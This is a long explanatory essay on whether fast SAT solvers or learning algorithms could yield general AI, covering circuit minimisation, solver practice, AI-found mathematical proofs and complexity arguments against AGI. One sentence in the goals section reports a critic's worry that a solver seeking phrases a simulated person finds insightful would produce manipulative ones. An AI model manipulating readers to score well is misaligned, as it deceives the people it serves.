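Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* looks for one learning method that could do the work of all the others. In a 2016 blog post of the same name, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued that such a method would have to find a minimum-sized circuit, because circuits can represent every kind of model in the book, and that this is possible if P = NP. Domingos had suggested that an algorithm able to learn to solve satisfiability would have a good claim to being the master algorithm, but Fortnow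 seemed to doubt that anyone would find one.

A solver could also plan. In the online discussion *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* (3-SAT is an NP-complete form of SAT with three variables per rule), one participant describes an agent that runs two searches. It first looks for a model of limited size and running time that reproduces its observations to within a set error. It then looks for a sequence of actions that would probably bring about a chosen outcome according to the model. Calculating exact probabilities may be harder than any problem in NP, but the agent could instead look for a plan that succeeds in at least 95 of 100 simulated futures, which is an NP problem.

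### Learning a rule with SAT

Suppose a hidden rule turns three input bits, a, b and c, into one output bit. The rule is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. It ignores c, but the learner doesn't know that, and sees only six of the eight rows:

| a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
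| 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |

Each missing output could be 0 or 1, so four functions fit the six known rows. If any operation on two bits counts as one gate, these are their smallest circuits:

| Output for 0, 1, 1 | Output for 1, 0, 1 | Smallest circuit | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a XOR b | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | (a XOR b) AND NOT c | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | b XOR (a AND (b OR NOT c)) | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | a XOR (b AND (a OR NOT c)) | 3 |

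Only a XOR b can be built with a single gate, so a learner that prefers the smallest circuit correctly predicts 1 for both missing rows.

A SAT solver can find this circuit by checking whether any circuit of s gates fits the known rows, starting with s = 1 and adding a gate each time none does. Some variables in the formula given to the solver describe each gate's design, which consists of the two signals it reads and its output for each of their four combinations. Other variables represent each gate's output in each known row. The formula requires every gate to follow its design and the last gate's output to match the data.

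With s = 1, the gate cannot read only a and c, because the first two rows have the same a and c but different outputs. The first and third rows rule out b and c in the same way. The gate must therefore read a and b, and the data determine its output for all four combinations of their values. The formula is satisfiable, so the search stops. If the data had required a larger circuit, the formula would have been unsatisfiable at each smaller size, which would have proved that no smaller circuit fits.

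But the learner hasn't proved that the rule is a XOR b. If c were an off switch, the hidden rule would be the two-gate circuit in the table, and both predictions would be wrong.

### Why short descriptions predict well

One reason to trust short descriptions is that there are few of them, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. Fewer than 2^101 descriptions have at most 100 bits. A rule that is wrong in at least 10% of cases fits m random examples with probability at most 0.9^m. The chance that any such rule with a description this short fits them all is therefore below

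2^101 × 0.9^m

which falls under 1% at about 710 examples. More generally, as Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022) explain in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to

(L + log(1/δ) + constant) / ε

where L is the length of the true rule's shortest description, ε the error rate one will accept and δ the acceptable chance of failure. This guarantee holds only for new cases from the same source as the examples. It doesn't apply to the XOR table if the two missing rows never turn up in training.

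Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, is the ideal behind this approach. It uses computer programs instead of circuits and combines the predictions of all the programs that fit. Imagine tossing a coin to choose each bit of a program. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). The probability that a computer running the random program outputs a sequence x is then

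P(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p))

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. To predict the next bit, one compares P for x followed by 0 with P for x followed by 1. A 10-bit program counts 32 times as much as a 15-bit one, and a program that contradicts the data drops out. Hutter's AIXI weights its hypotheses in the same way.

Even a fast SAT solver would not make it possible to compute P, because some programs run forever without producing the data and no general method can identify them all. AIXI can't be run for the same reason. A short program that has printed nothing for a year might print the right sequence tomorrow and outweigh every explanation found so far. Running more programs for longer gives ever closer lower bounds on P, but there is no way to tell how far they are from the true value.

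*A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023) avoids the halting problem by using circuits, which always finish. Each circuit takes a position in a sequence as input and returns the bit at that position. A simple predictor finds the smallest circuit that reproduces the bits so far and uses it to predict the next one. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the smallest circuit that fits must grow by at least one gate. If a 1,000-gate circuit generates a sequence of a million bits, the predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, not counting those made when equally small circuits disagree and it has to guess.

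### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

A fast solver for NP-complete problems could determine whether a circuit of s gates fits a set of data, because that question is in NP. It is less obvious whether a fast method for finding the smallest circuit that fits the data would also solve every problem in NP. If it wouldn't, learning by finding such circuits might be feasible even if P and NP differ.

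Theorists have mostly studied the version in which every row of the table is known. Leonid Levin reportedly delayed publishing his work on NP-completeness because he hoped to include this problem (Hirahara, 2022, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*). In June 2026 it was still a major open question whether the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026, *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*).

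However, finding the smallest circuit for a function is very unlikely to be easy. Modern cryptography relies on functions whose outputs look random even though a short secret key determines them. The table of such a function has a small circuit, whereas a truly random table almost never does. A fast way of finding smallest circuits could tell the two apart and so break the encryption. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) notes that it would also factor large numbers. In his 2016 post, Fortnow accepted both consequences but doubted that circuit minimisation is NP-hard.

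But a learner never has the complete table. In 2022 Hirahara proved that the version with missing rows, as in the XOR example, is NP-hard under randomised reductions, which use random numbers to translate one problem into another. Approximation is hard too, because it is NP-hard to distinguish tables that a circuit of a given size fits perfectly from tables on which even somewhat larger circuits do little better than chance.

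Hirahara proved a similar result for short programs that run quickly. In the cases that have a short program, the hidden rule is an XOR of some of the input bits. The standard method for solving linear equations quickly finds such a rule that fits the data, but deciding whether any such rule has a short description is hard. Fitting data can therefore be easy even when compressing them is as hard as anything in NP.

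Fortnow may still be right about complete tables, but Hirahara's result means that a perfect circuit-minimising learner and a fast SAT solver are either both possible or both impossible, if both can use random numbers.

For complete tables, the evidence is mixed. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Hirahara and Rahul Ilango that even estimating the minimum size to within a constant factor is NP-hard, given several strong but plausible assumptions. But Allender and Hirahara showed that if secure cryptography of a basic kind exists, estimating the minimum size very roughly is neither in P nor NP-complete. Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, argue from stronger cryptographic assumptions that the usual style of NP-hardness proof, which Hirahara and Ilango did not use, cannot work for some approximate versions. *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of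 Computing Circuit Complexity* helps explain why progress has been slow, because it shows that an ordinary proof of NP-hardness would also settle other long-standing questions about which complexity classes differ.

### Slow solvers, slow rules and noisy data

A proof that P = NP might be useless in practice. If the best method took n^10000 steps, nobody could run it even for n = 2. Much smaller powers can also be too slow. The table gives the time that a chip doing 10^15 steps per second would need if n is the number of bits of data:

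| Data | n² steps | n⁴ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 6 millionths of a second | 11 hours |
| 1 megabyte | 0.06 seconds | 130,000 years |
| 1 terabyte | 2,000 years | 10^29 years |

These times are optimistic because the SAT formula is much longer than the data. With a million known rows and a thousand gates, the formula needs a billion variables just for the gates' outputs.

Aaronson finds a running time like n^10000 implausible, and says that if one turned up, the finite problems would still be what mattered. Gödel asked for something stronger than P = NP, a method whose running time grows as n or n². With an n² method, ten thousand chips could process the terabyte in about 74 days, using about an eighth of the computation in the largest published estimate for training an AI model. The argument for AGI therefore needs a practical solver, which P = NP would not guarantee.

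A different problem arises when a simple rule takes a long time to compute. The Mandelbrot set is an intricate shape that a few lines of code can draw. For each point c, the program starts with z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. If z never escapes to infinity, the point belongs to the set. Programs usually stop after a fixed number of repetitions, say 1,000. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate set of gates for every repetition. At tens of thousands of gates per multiplication, the straightforward circuit would have tens of millions of gates. If there are too few examples to determine a circuit that large, the smallest circuit that fits them will probably be a crude outline of the set, reliable only well away from the edge.

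Pinon and colleagues compared how many examples are needed to learn the shortest program and the smallest circuit. If programs may run for any length of time, learning the shortest program can require exponentially fewer examples. If programs must finish within n^c steps on an n-bit input, the largest saving they can prove with their method is about n^c, apart from a logarithmic factor. They did not count the computation needed to find the shortest program or smallest circuit.

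The obvious remedy is to search only for short programs that finish within a time limit. Aaronson suggests looking for the shortest program that outputs Shakespeare's works within 100 million operations. A computer can check any candidate by running it, so the search remains an NP problem. The search still can't find rules that take longer than the limit to run, and raising the limit makes the SAT formula longer. Aaronson admits that the shortest program might be a dull text compressor, but says that the search would find a simulation of Shakespeare's brain if that were shorter. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, 100 million operations cover a ten-millionth of a second of brain activity, so the limit would have to be far higher to allow such a simulation.

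Errors in the data also cause trouble. Suppose someone records the output for 1, 1, 1 in the XOR table as 1 instead of 0. No single gate now fits, and two circuits tie at two gates:

a XOR (b AND NOT c)
b XOR (a AND NOT c)

Each predicts one of the missing rows correctly and the other incorrectly. The one wrong entry has made the learner worse, because the learner has to fit it.

A better learner would minimise the combined length of the circuit's description and a list of exceptions. Specifying one gate here takes about 5.6 bits, 4 to choose among 16 operations and 1.6 to choose among three pairs of inputs. Naming one of the six known rows as an exception takes another 2.6 bits, for a total of 8.2. Either two-gate circuit takes about 12.2 bits, so the learner would again choose a XOR b. Deciding whether a description exists within a given total length is still an NP problem.

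Noise therefore changes the question, but the argument still holds. The learner still needs a sensible penalty for exceptions, because if the penalty is too small, it will dismiss real patterns as mistakes. Noise doesn't necessarily make the search easier either. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, shows that NP is hard for typical instances exactly when a version of this trade-off, estimating the shortest description of noisy data, is hard for typical instances.

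### Who supplies the goals and the data?

A solver needs a precise question. One participant in the *3-SAT* discussion objected that a solver could not help build an intelligent machine, because nobody can define intelligence rigorously. Another replied that no definition was necessary, because an agent could act intelligently by learning a model from its observations and searching for actions that produce a stated outcome.

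This is a good reply for goals that are easy to state, such as a higher bank balance. For goals that people recognise but can't define, a solver could learn the definition from labelled examples, as it might learn to recognise a handwritten 7. But searching for the best action under a learned definition tends to favour actions that the definition mistakenly rates highly. Someone in the same discussion proposed using a solver to find short phrases that a simulated person would judge to be insights. A critic worried that many of these phrases would manipulate the reader into judging them insightful.

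Even a perfect solver can only use evidence that exists. Given a hundred Fibonacci numbers, it would find the simple rule that generates them. Share prices and Shakespeare's plays may not have a comparably simple rule. Participants also pointed out that any regularity in share prices would probably disappear once several traders had solvers.

A solver could help choose what to observe next. For example, it could find the smallest circuits that fit the data so far, then search for an input on which they give different outputs. An experiment on that input would rule out at least one of them. Somebody would still have to run the experiment, and a drug trial would take as long as it does now. Human scientists face the same limits, so this is an objection to calling a solver all-knowing, but not to calling it generally intelligent.

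### What theorists believe, and what quantum computers would change

Aaronson calls P ≠ NP the "standard opinion". Goldberg and colleagues also call "standard" the assumption that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. This assumption is stronger, because if P equaled NP, NP would also equal coNP. If P ≠ NP, the argument from fast solvers to AGI starts from a false premise.

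That would not rule out AGI. A commenter on Fortnow's post pointed out that an AGI only needs to solve problems that people can solve, not those that are hard for every computer. Another said that a learning method only has to work on real data, not on the worst possible inputs. Baum's picture of the mind supports both comments, since in it people are generally intelligent with only a collection of approximate tricks.

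Some proposals try to use physics to solve NP-hard problems quickly. One such problem is finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, which, according to a popular story, soap films do instantly. Aaronson tested this by dipping two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but not always, and it was less reliable with more pegs.

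Quantum computers are a more serious proposal. Describing the state of an n-bit quantum computer takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, one for each assignment of n variables. Measuring the computer reveals only one assignment, with a probability that depends on its amplitude, so it can't solve a SAT formula just by trying all the assignments at once, as popular articles often claim. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of correct answers large. Peter Shor found a way to do this for factoring, but most researchers don't think that factoring is NP-complete.

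In 1994 Charles Bennett and colleagues showed that a quantum computer needs about √N steps to find one marked item among N unless it can exploit some structure in the problem. Lov Grover soon found an algorithm that achieves this. A SAT formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, so Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) steps. At 10^15 steps per second, trying every assignment of 100 variables would take 40 million years, while Grover's algorithm would take about a second on an equally fast quantum computer. With 300 variables, Grover's algorithm would need more than 10^22 years.

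Quantum search therefore doubles the number of variables a solver can handle, but the work still grows exponentially. In a blog post, Fortnow and Gasarch (2005) answer "No" to the question of whether any physical device could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, but nobody has proved this. A quantum algorithm could do better than Grover's by exploiting the structure of a formula, as ordinary solvers do. One such method, the quantum adiabatic algorithm, looked promising in simulations with up to 20 variables, but other researchers then constructed formulas on which its standard version takes exponential time.

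## How far do real constraint solvers get?

Companies routinely solve SAT formulas with millions of variables, even though every solver in practical use takes exponential time in the worst case. Chip makers use solvers to check that a redesigned circuit still computes the same function, and software firms use them to look for bugs. Yet the same solvers can fail on formulas with a few hundred variables.

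### How a solver learns from a bad guess

Solvers read a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of alternatives joined by "or", and at least one of them must hold. Here is a formula with five variables:

1. not C or D
2. not A or not D or E
3. not A or not D or not E
4. not B or C or D
5. B or E

The solver starts by guessing that A is true. Every clause still has at least two ways to hold, so nothing follows. Nothing follows from its next guess, that B is true, either. Then it guesses that C is true. Clause 1 now has only one way left to hold, so D must be true. This inference is called propagation. Clause 2 then requires E to be true and clause 3 requires it to be false, which is a conflict.

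The solver now works out what caused the conflict. Whatever the value of E, clauses 2 and 3 cannot both hold if A and D are true, so the solver adds a new clause:

6. not A or not D

B had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver jumps back past the guesses about C and B and keeps only the guess that A is true. Clause 6 makes D false, clause 1 makes C false, clause 4 makes B false and clause 5 makes E true. All the clauses now hold, so the formula is satisfiable.

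A typical solver from the early 1990s would have reversed only its last guess. With A and B true and C false, clause 4 makes D true, and clauses 2 and 3 conflict again. In a large formula, such a solver can repeat one mistake millions of times, once for every combination of irrelevant guesses.

If a conflict arises when no guesses are left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable. The learned clauses then serve as a proof, because each follows from earlier ones and a separate program can check them in order.

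This method, conflict-driven clause learning, became the dominant one in the late 1990s, and programmers have since made it much faster. For instance, a clause forces a value only when all but one of its alternatives have failed. A solver therefore needs to watch only two alternatives per clause and can ignore most clauses after most guesses. Solvers also restart often, keeping much of what they have learned, and delete learned clauses that seem useless.

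### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

A formula that describes a chip may have a million variables, but most of them stand for gate outputs. Once the solver fixes the chip's inputs, propagation determines the rest. Engineers also build chips from modules with few connections between them. A conflict therefore tends to have a local cause, and the solver can learn a short clause that rules out many later mistakes.

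Random formulas have no modules. When each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, the hardest formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable, the ratio at which satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are about equally common. Proving such a formula unsatisfiable becomes impractical above roughly several hundred variables. Better guessing would not change this much. A basic clause-learning solver derives every new clause by combining old ones, as in the example. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that such proofs are almost always exponentially long for random unsatisfiable formulas.

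Cryptographers deliberately remove structure, so that in a good cipher, changing one bit of the key alters about half the bits of the output. A solver usually detects a wrong guess about the key only after assigning values to almost all the other variables, and the clause it learns contains so many variables that it rarely applies again. The formula for a modern cipher can be much smaller than one from an industrial problem and still be impossible to solve in practice.

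These explanations mostly come after the fact, since nobody can reliably predict from a new formula how long a solver will need. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) say in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* that researchers still lack a good theoretical understanding of why solvers do so well in practice.

### Two decades of progress

Fichte and his colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress came from better programs and how much from faster computers. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and on a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved:

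| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Newer solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer solved slightly more problems than old software on the new one. Replacing both solved 138 more problems, twice the two separate gains combined. The team also ran teaching versions of several algorithms by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, all written in a similar style. On the 2019 computer, his basic solver without clause learning solved 4 problems, and his solver with it solved 98.

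The comparison could be biased in either direction. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had since tuned their solvers on them, which favours the newer programs. But the team excluded solvers that use many processors at once, which left out one of the main improvements in hardware.

More processors do not always help much, as the 2026 SAT Competition shows. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by one of the winning teams, gives the results:

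| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The cloud winner solved one more problem than the parallel winner in a fifth of the time, using 25 times as many cores. It was also the only qualified entrant in its track. SAtRes does not give the total number of problems, so the success rate can't be calculated from these counts. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allow for 300 to 600 problems. They also require main-track solvers to supply a certificate for every answer.

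Solvers have also settled open questions in mathematics. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Can someone colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour? In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek gave each number a variable, true for red and false for blue, and wrote two clauses for each triple. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

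(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅)

They found a colouring that works up to 7,824 and proved that none works up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2355 ways to colour that many numbers. The team divided the search into about a million cases and finished in roughly two days on 800 cores. The proof filled 200 terabytes. A second program checked it, but it is too long for a person to read, and it does not explain why the limit is 7,825.

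### Solvers that write programs

In program synthesis, a solver looks for a program that fits a set of examples. Suppose the examples are 50 English verbs with their past tenses, and the program must be a rule of the form "add these two letters". The solver looks for the two letters that produce the correct past tense for the most verbs. On one such list, the best choice is "ed", which works for 20 verbs, including "walk" and "open". Of the other 30, five need only a "d" (dance, danced), five change a "y" (copy, copied), nine double a consonant (plan, planned) and eleven are irregular (go, went).

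There are only 676 pairs of letters, so this search is trivial. Covering more verbs requires a richer rule language that can test the last letters and delete or repeat them. If each step of a program can be any of 20 instructions, there are about 3 million programs with five steps, 10^13 with ten and 10^26 with twenty. Clause learning rules out many programs at a time, but the formula grows with both the length of the program and the amount of data, as it does in the search for small circuits.

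Programmers usually make synthesis practical by narrowing the search. In sketching, a person writes most of the program and leaves gaps for the solver. The solver fills the gaps to fit a few examples, then searches for an input that makes the program fail and adds it to the examples. This works well for short, intricate pieces of code but requires someone who already knows the program's outline.

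A faster solver would not fix everything in the verb example either. "Regret" doubles its last letter and "offer" does not, because the stress falls on the second syllable of "regret" and the first of "offer". Spelling does not show stress, so the solver could memorise each verb but could not find the real rule until someone noticed that stress matters and added it to the data.

### Cyc and the cost of writing everything down

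Most tasks at work leave out far more information than a note about stress. A manager who asks for "a good plan for the Leeds office" has not defined "good", and a solver cannot start until somebody does.

The most ambitious attempt to supply such definitions was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His staff wrote common-sense rules by hand in a formal language, such as the rule that people stay dead once they die. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough rules to learn the rest by reading ordinary text. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and facts, nearly a hundred times as many, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. It had some commercial customers but never learned from text as Lenat had hoped.

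In an often-told story, Cyc was told that a man named Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Its knowledge base stated that people have no electrical parts, and it represented Fred while shaving as something that included the razor. It therefore generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. The question followed logically from the rules, and nobody had thought to write one that would have prevented it. Rules for different settings also contradicted each other, since vampires exist in *Dracula* but not in Romania, for example. Lenat's team therefore divided the rules into thousands of separate contexts.

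Search was also a problem for Cyc. General theorem proving was so slow on a collection of this size that the team built more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules. A fast solver would have made those modules unnecessary, but the staff would still have had to write the rules.

Large language models acquired much of this common sense from text, without anyone encoding it by hand. They can also translate an ordinary request into formulas for a solver, which makes specifications much less work to write. But nobody can prove such a translation correct, because the original request has no exact meaning to compare it with.

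### Learned guesses and exact checks

Mathematics is an exception, since mathematicians already state their problems precisely. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for mathematics. A system can therefore guess freely and rely on Lean to reject the mistakes.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that treats proof as a game. A neural network suggests the next step, Lean accepts or rejects it, and a search follows the most promising lines. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the successful steps again. According to Nature Asia (2025), the training data included 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but the system could still practise on the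 mistranslated problems.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a wrong translation would have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong thing. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

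By 2026, AI systems were producing research. In August, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems, each open for at least a decade, and that OpenAI had published complete Lean proofs of all ten. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results and checked less thoroughly than the ten proofs.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof, which leaves about 216 without one. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on. It repaired another 14. Lean is very good at catching sign errors, so the withdrawals are evidence about the risk in the results without a complete Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or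 repairable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

The 372 results are also a selection. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems posed. This is still extraordinary for open research problems, at an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until outsiders can use the model.

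Even a complete Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A similar gap had already appeared in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper.

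The mathematician Benjamin Friedman has a more general objection. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself. His objection matters a great deal to mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true, but less for judging whether a machine can solve hard problems, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone having read it.

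### A claimed theorem about SAT itself

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Under this 1999 hypothesis, there is some fixed δ above zero such that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the worst formulas with n variables. OpenAI's model reportedly found an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

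Such an algorithm could still be very slow. One that takes 2^(n / log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would still need about 2^50,000 steps for a formula with a million variables. The claim also leaves open whether P equals NP. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. If that figure is right, no computer will ever run it on a formula large enough to benefit.

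OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are leading an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not given a verdict by 7 November.

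### Do the hybrids favour solving or learning?

In these successes, Lean mostly checked proofs, which is the easy part of an NP problem. Learned systems found the proofs without exhaustive search, so when they failed on a problem, the failure didn't show whether a short proof existed. By contrast, a SAT solver that finishes without finding a colouring up to 7,825 has proved that there is none.

Learned systems can also find proofs without a checker. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary English and marked by people. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify, so the formal check came after the discovery. Formal proofs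 may still have helped to train these models, because a checker can mark any number of attempts and confident prose doesn't affect its marking.

Most of the October model's work was also not the kind that suits a SAT solver. A solver can sometimes find a counterexample by searching a finite range of possibilities, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Most of the other results are general proofs about infinitely many cases.

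The hybrids therefore use learning to find answers and exact methods to decide which answers to trust. SAT specialists already divide the work in a similar way. A competition solver relies on many rules of thumb that nobody has proved correct, and a much simpler program checks the certificates it produces. This arrangement can extend to software and chip design, where engineers can often state what a correct result is. No such checker exists for the Leeds office plan, so a learned system would have to write the plan without one, and the manager would have to judge the result.

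## Do mathematical arguments rule out general AI by learning?

No published mathematical argument rules out general AI by learning. The best-known one proves that some things are too hard for any computer to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable in this sense if no method solves it in time that grows only as a power of its size. They are arguing against companies that call AGI inevitable and psychologists who treat AI systems as models of the mind.

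### Dr. Ingenia's learning problem

The team imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The finished program must fit into K bits of memory.

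The program only has to match human behaviour slightly more often than a random guess would:

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation drawn from D, and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like. Random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so with ε = 0.001 the program needs to succeed at least 1.1% of the time. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as it produces such a program with some small probability δ. Both ε and δ can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by a power of their length.

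The team's "Ingenia Theorem" is that no method solves this problem in time that grows as a power of n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The theorem depends on the standard belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even using random numbers. The team grants that human thinking is a computation, and possibly a fast one, so the difficulty is in finding the program rather than running it.

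### How the proof works

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each consisting of n bits and a one-bit label. The task is to tell whether a fast program of at most k bits gets every label right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true. Hirahara showed in 2022, in work on learning short programs, that this puzzle is NP-hard.

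Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. One can give it the puzzle's examples, with the bits as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program is right clearly more than half the time, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If it does no better than chance, there is probably no perfect program. But the method might just have failed, so one repeats the procedure and keeps the best program. If the method works only 1% of the time, the probability that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which contradicts the standard belief that no such solution exists.

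From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to broad abilities such as language and perception. They argue that building the abilities separately would not help, because an easy way to build and combine the parts would be an easy way to build the whole.

### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

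Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step that treats the puzzle's labels as behaviours. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any examples that a fast program can generate. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on other examples of this kind. If the method has to work on all of them, the theorem is correct, but it is about learning in general. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples.

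The mathematics does not refer to people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to sort those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have sorted them well since 2012. It would also show that a computer cannot feasibly learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

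He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. Formulas with at most two variables per rule, like the one about Ann, Ben and Cy's meeting, are always quick to solve.

According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij's public comments treat it as significant that D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate it. He replies that sources meeting this restriction can still produce strings no person would ever write. Human behaviour is much more structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess.

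The proof also depends heavily on the limit on memory. In Hirahara's hard cases that have a short program, a rule that fits the examples is easy to find but takes about n bits to write down. With enough memory to store that rule, Ingenia could learn every one of these cases.

Human behaviour may include functions that are hard to learn at any program size. For instance, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and nobody can learn a good cipher from its output. Guerzhoy points out that learning may become easy if the examples include the person's intermediate steps. If the examples leave out a secret key, prediction is impossible, but this is uninteresting because an AGI would need to know how to encrypt a message, not what a stranger's secret key would produce.

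A working proof would need an exact definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some kinds of rule over others. No method is best for every problem, but one might suit human behaviour very well. Children are some evidence that this is possible, since they learn to speak and behave like the people around them in a few years. But they start with brains shaped by evolution, and the theorem gives no estimate of how hard it would be for engineers to find an equally good starting point.

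Language models pick the exact next word of an unfamiliar text far more often than a random guess from their vocabulary would. This is evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' expectation that real AI systems will fail even the theorem's low standard for success. A program can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly all the time. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, so a program that is right on 99% of them is wrong on about 10^299.

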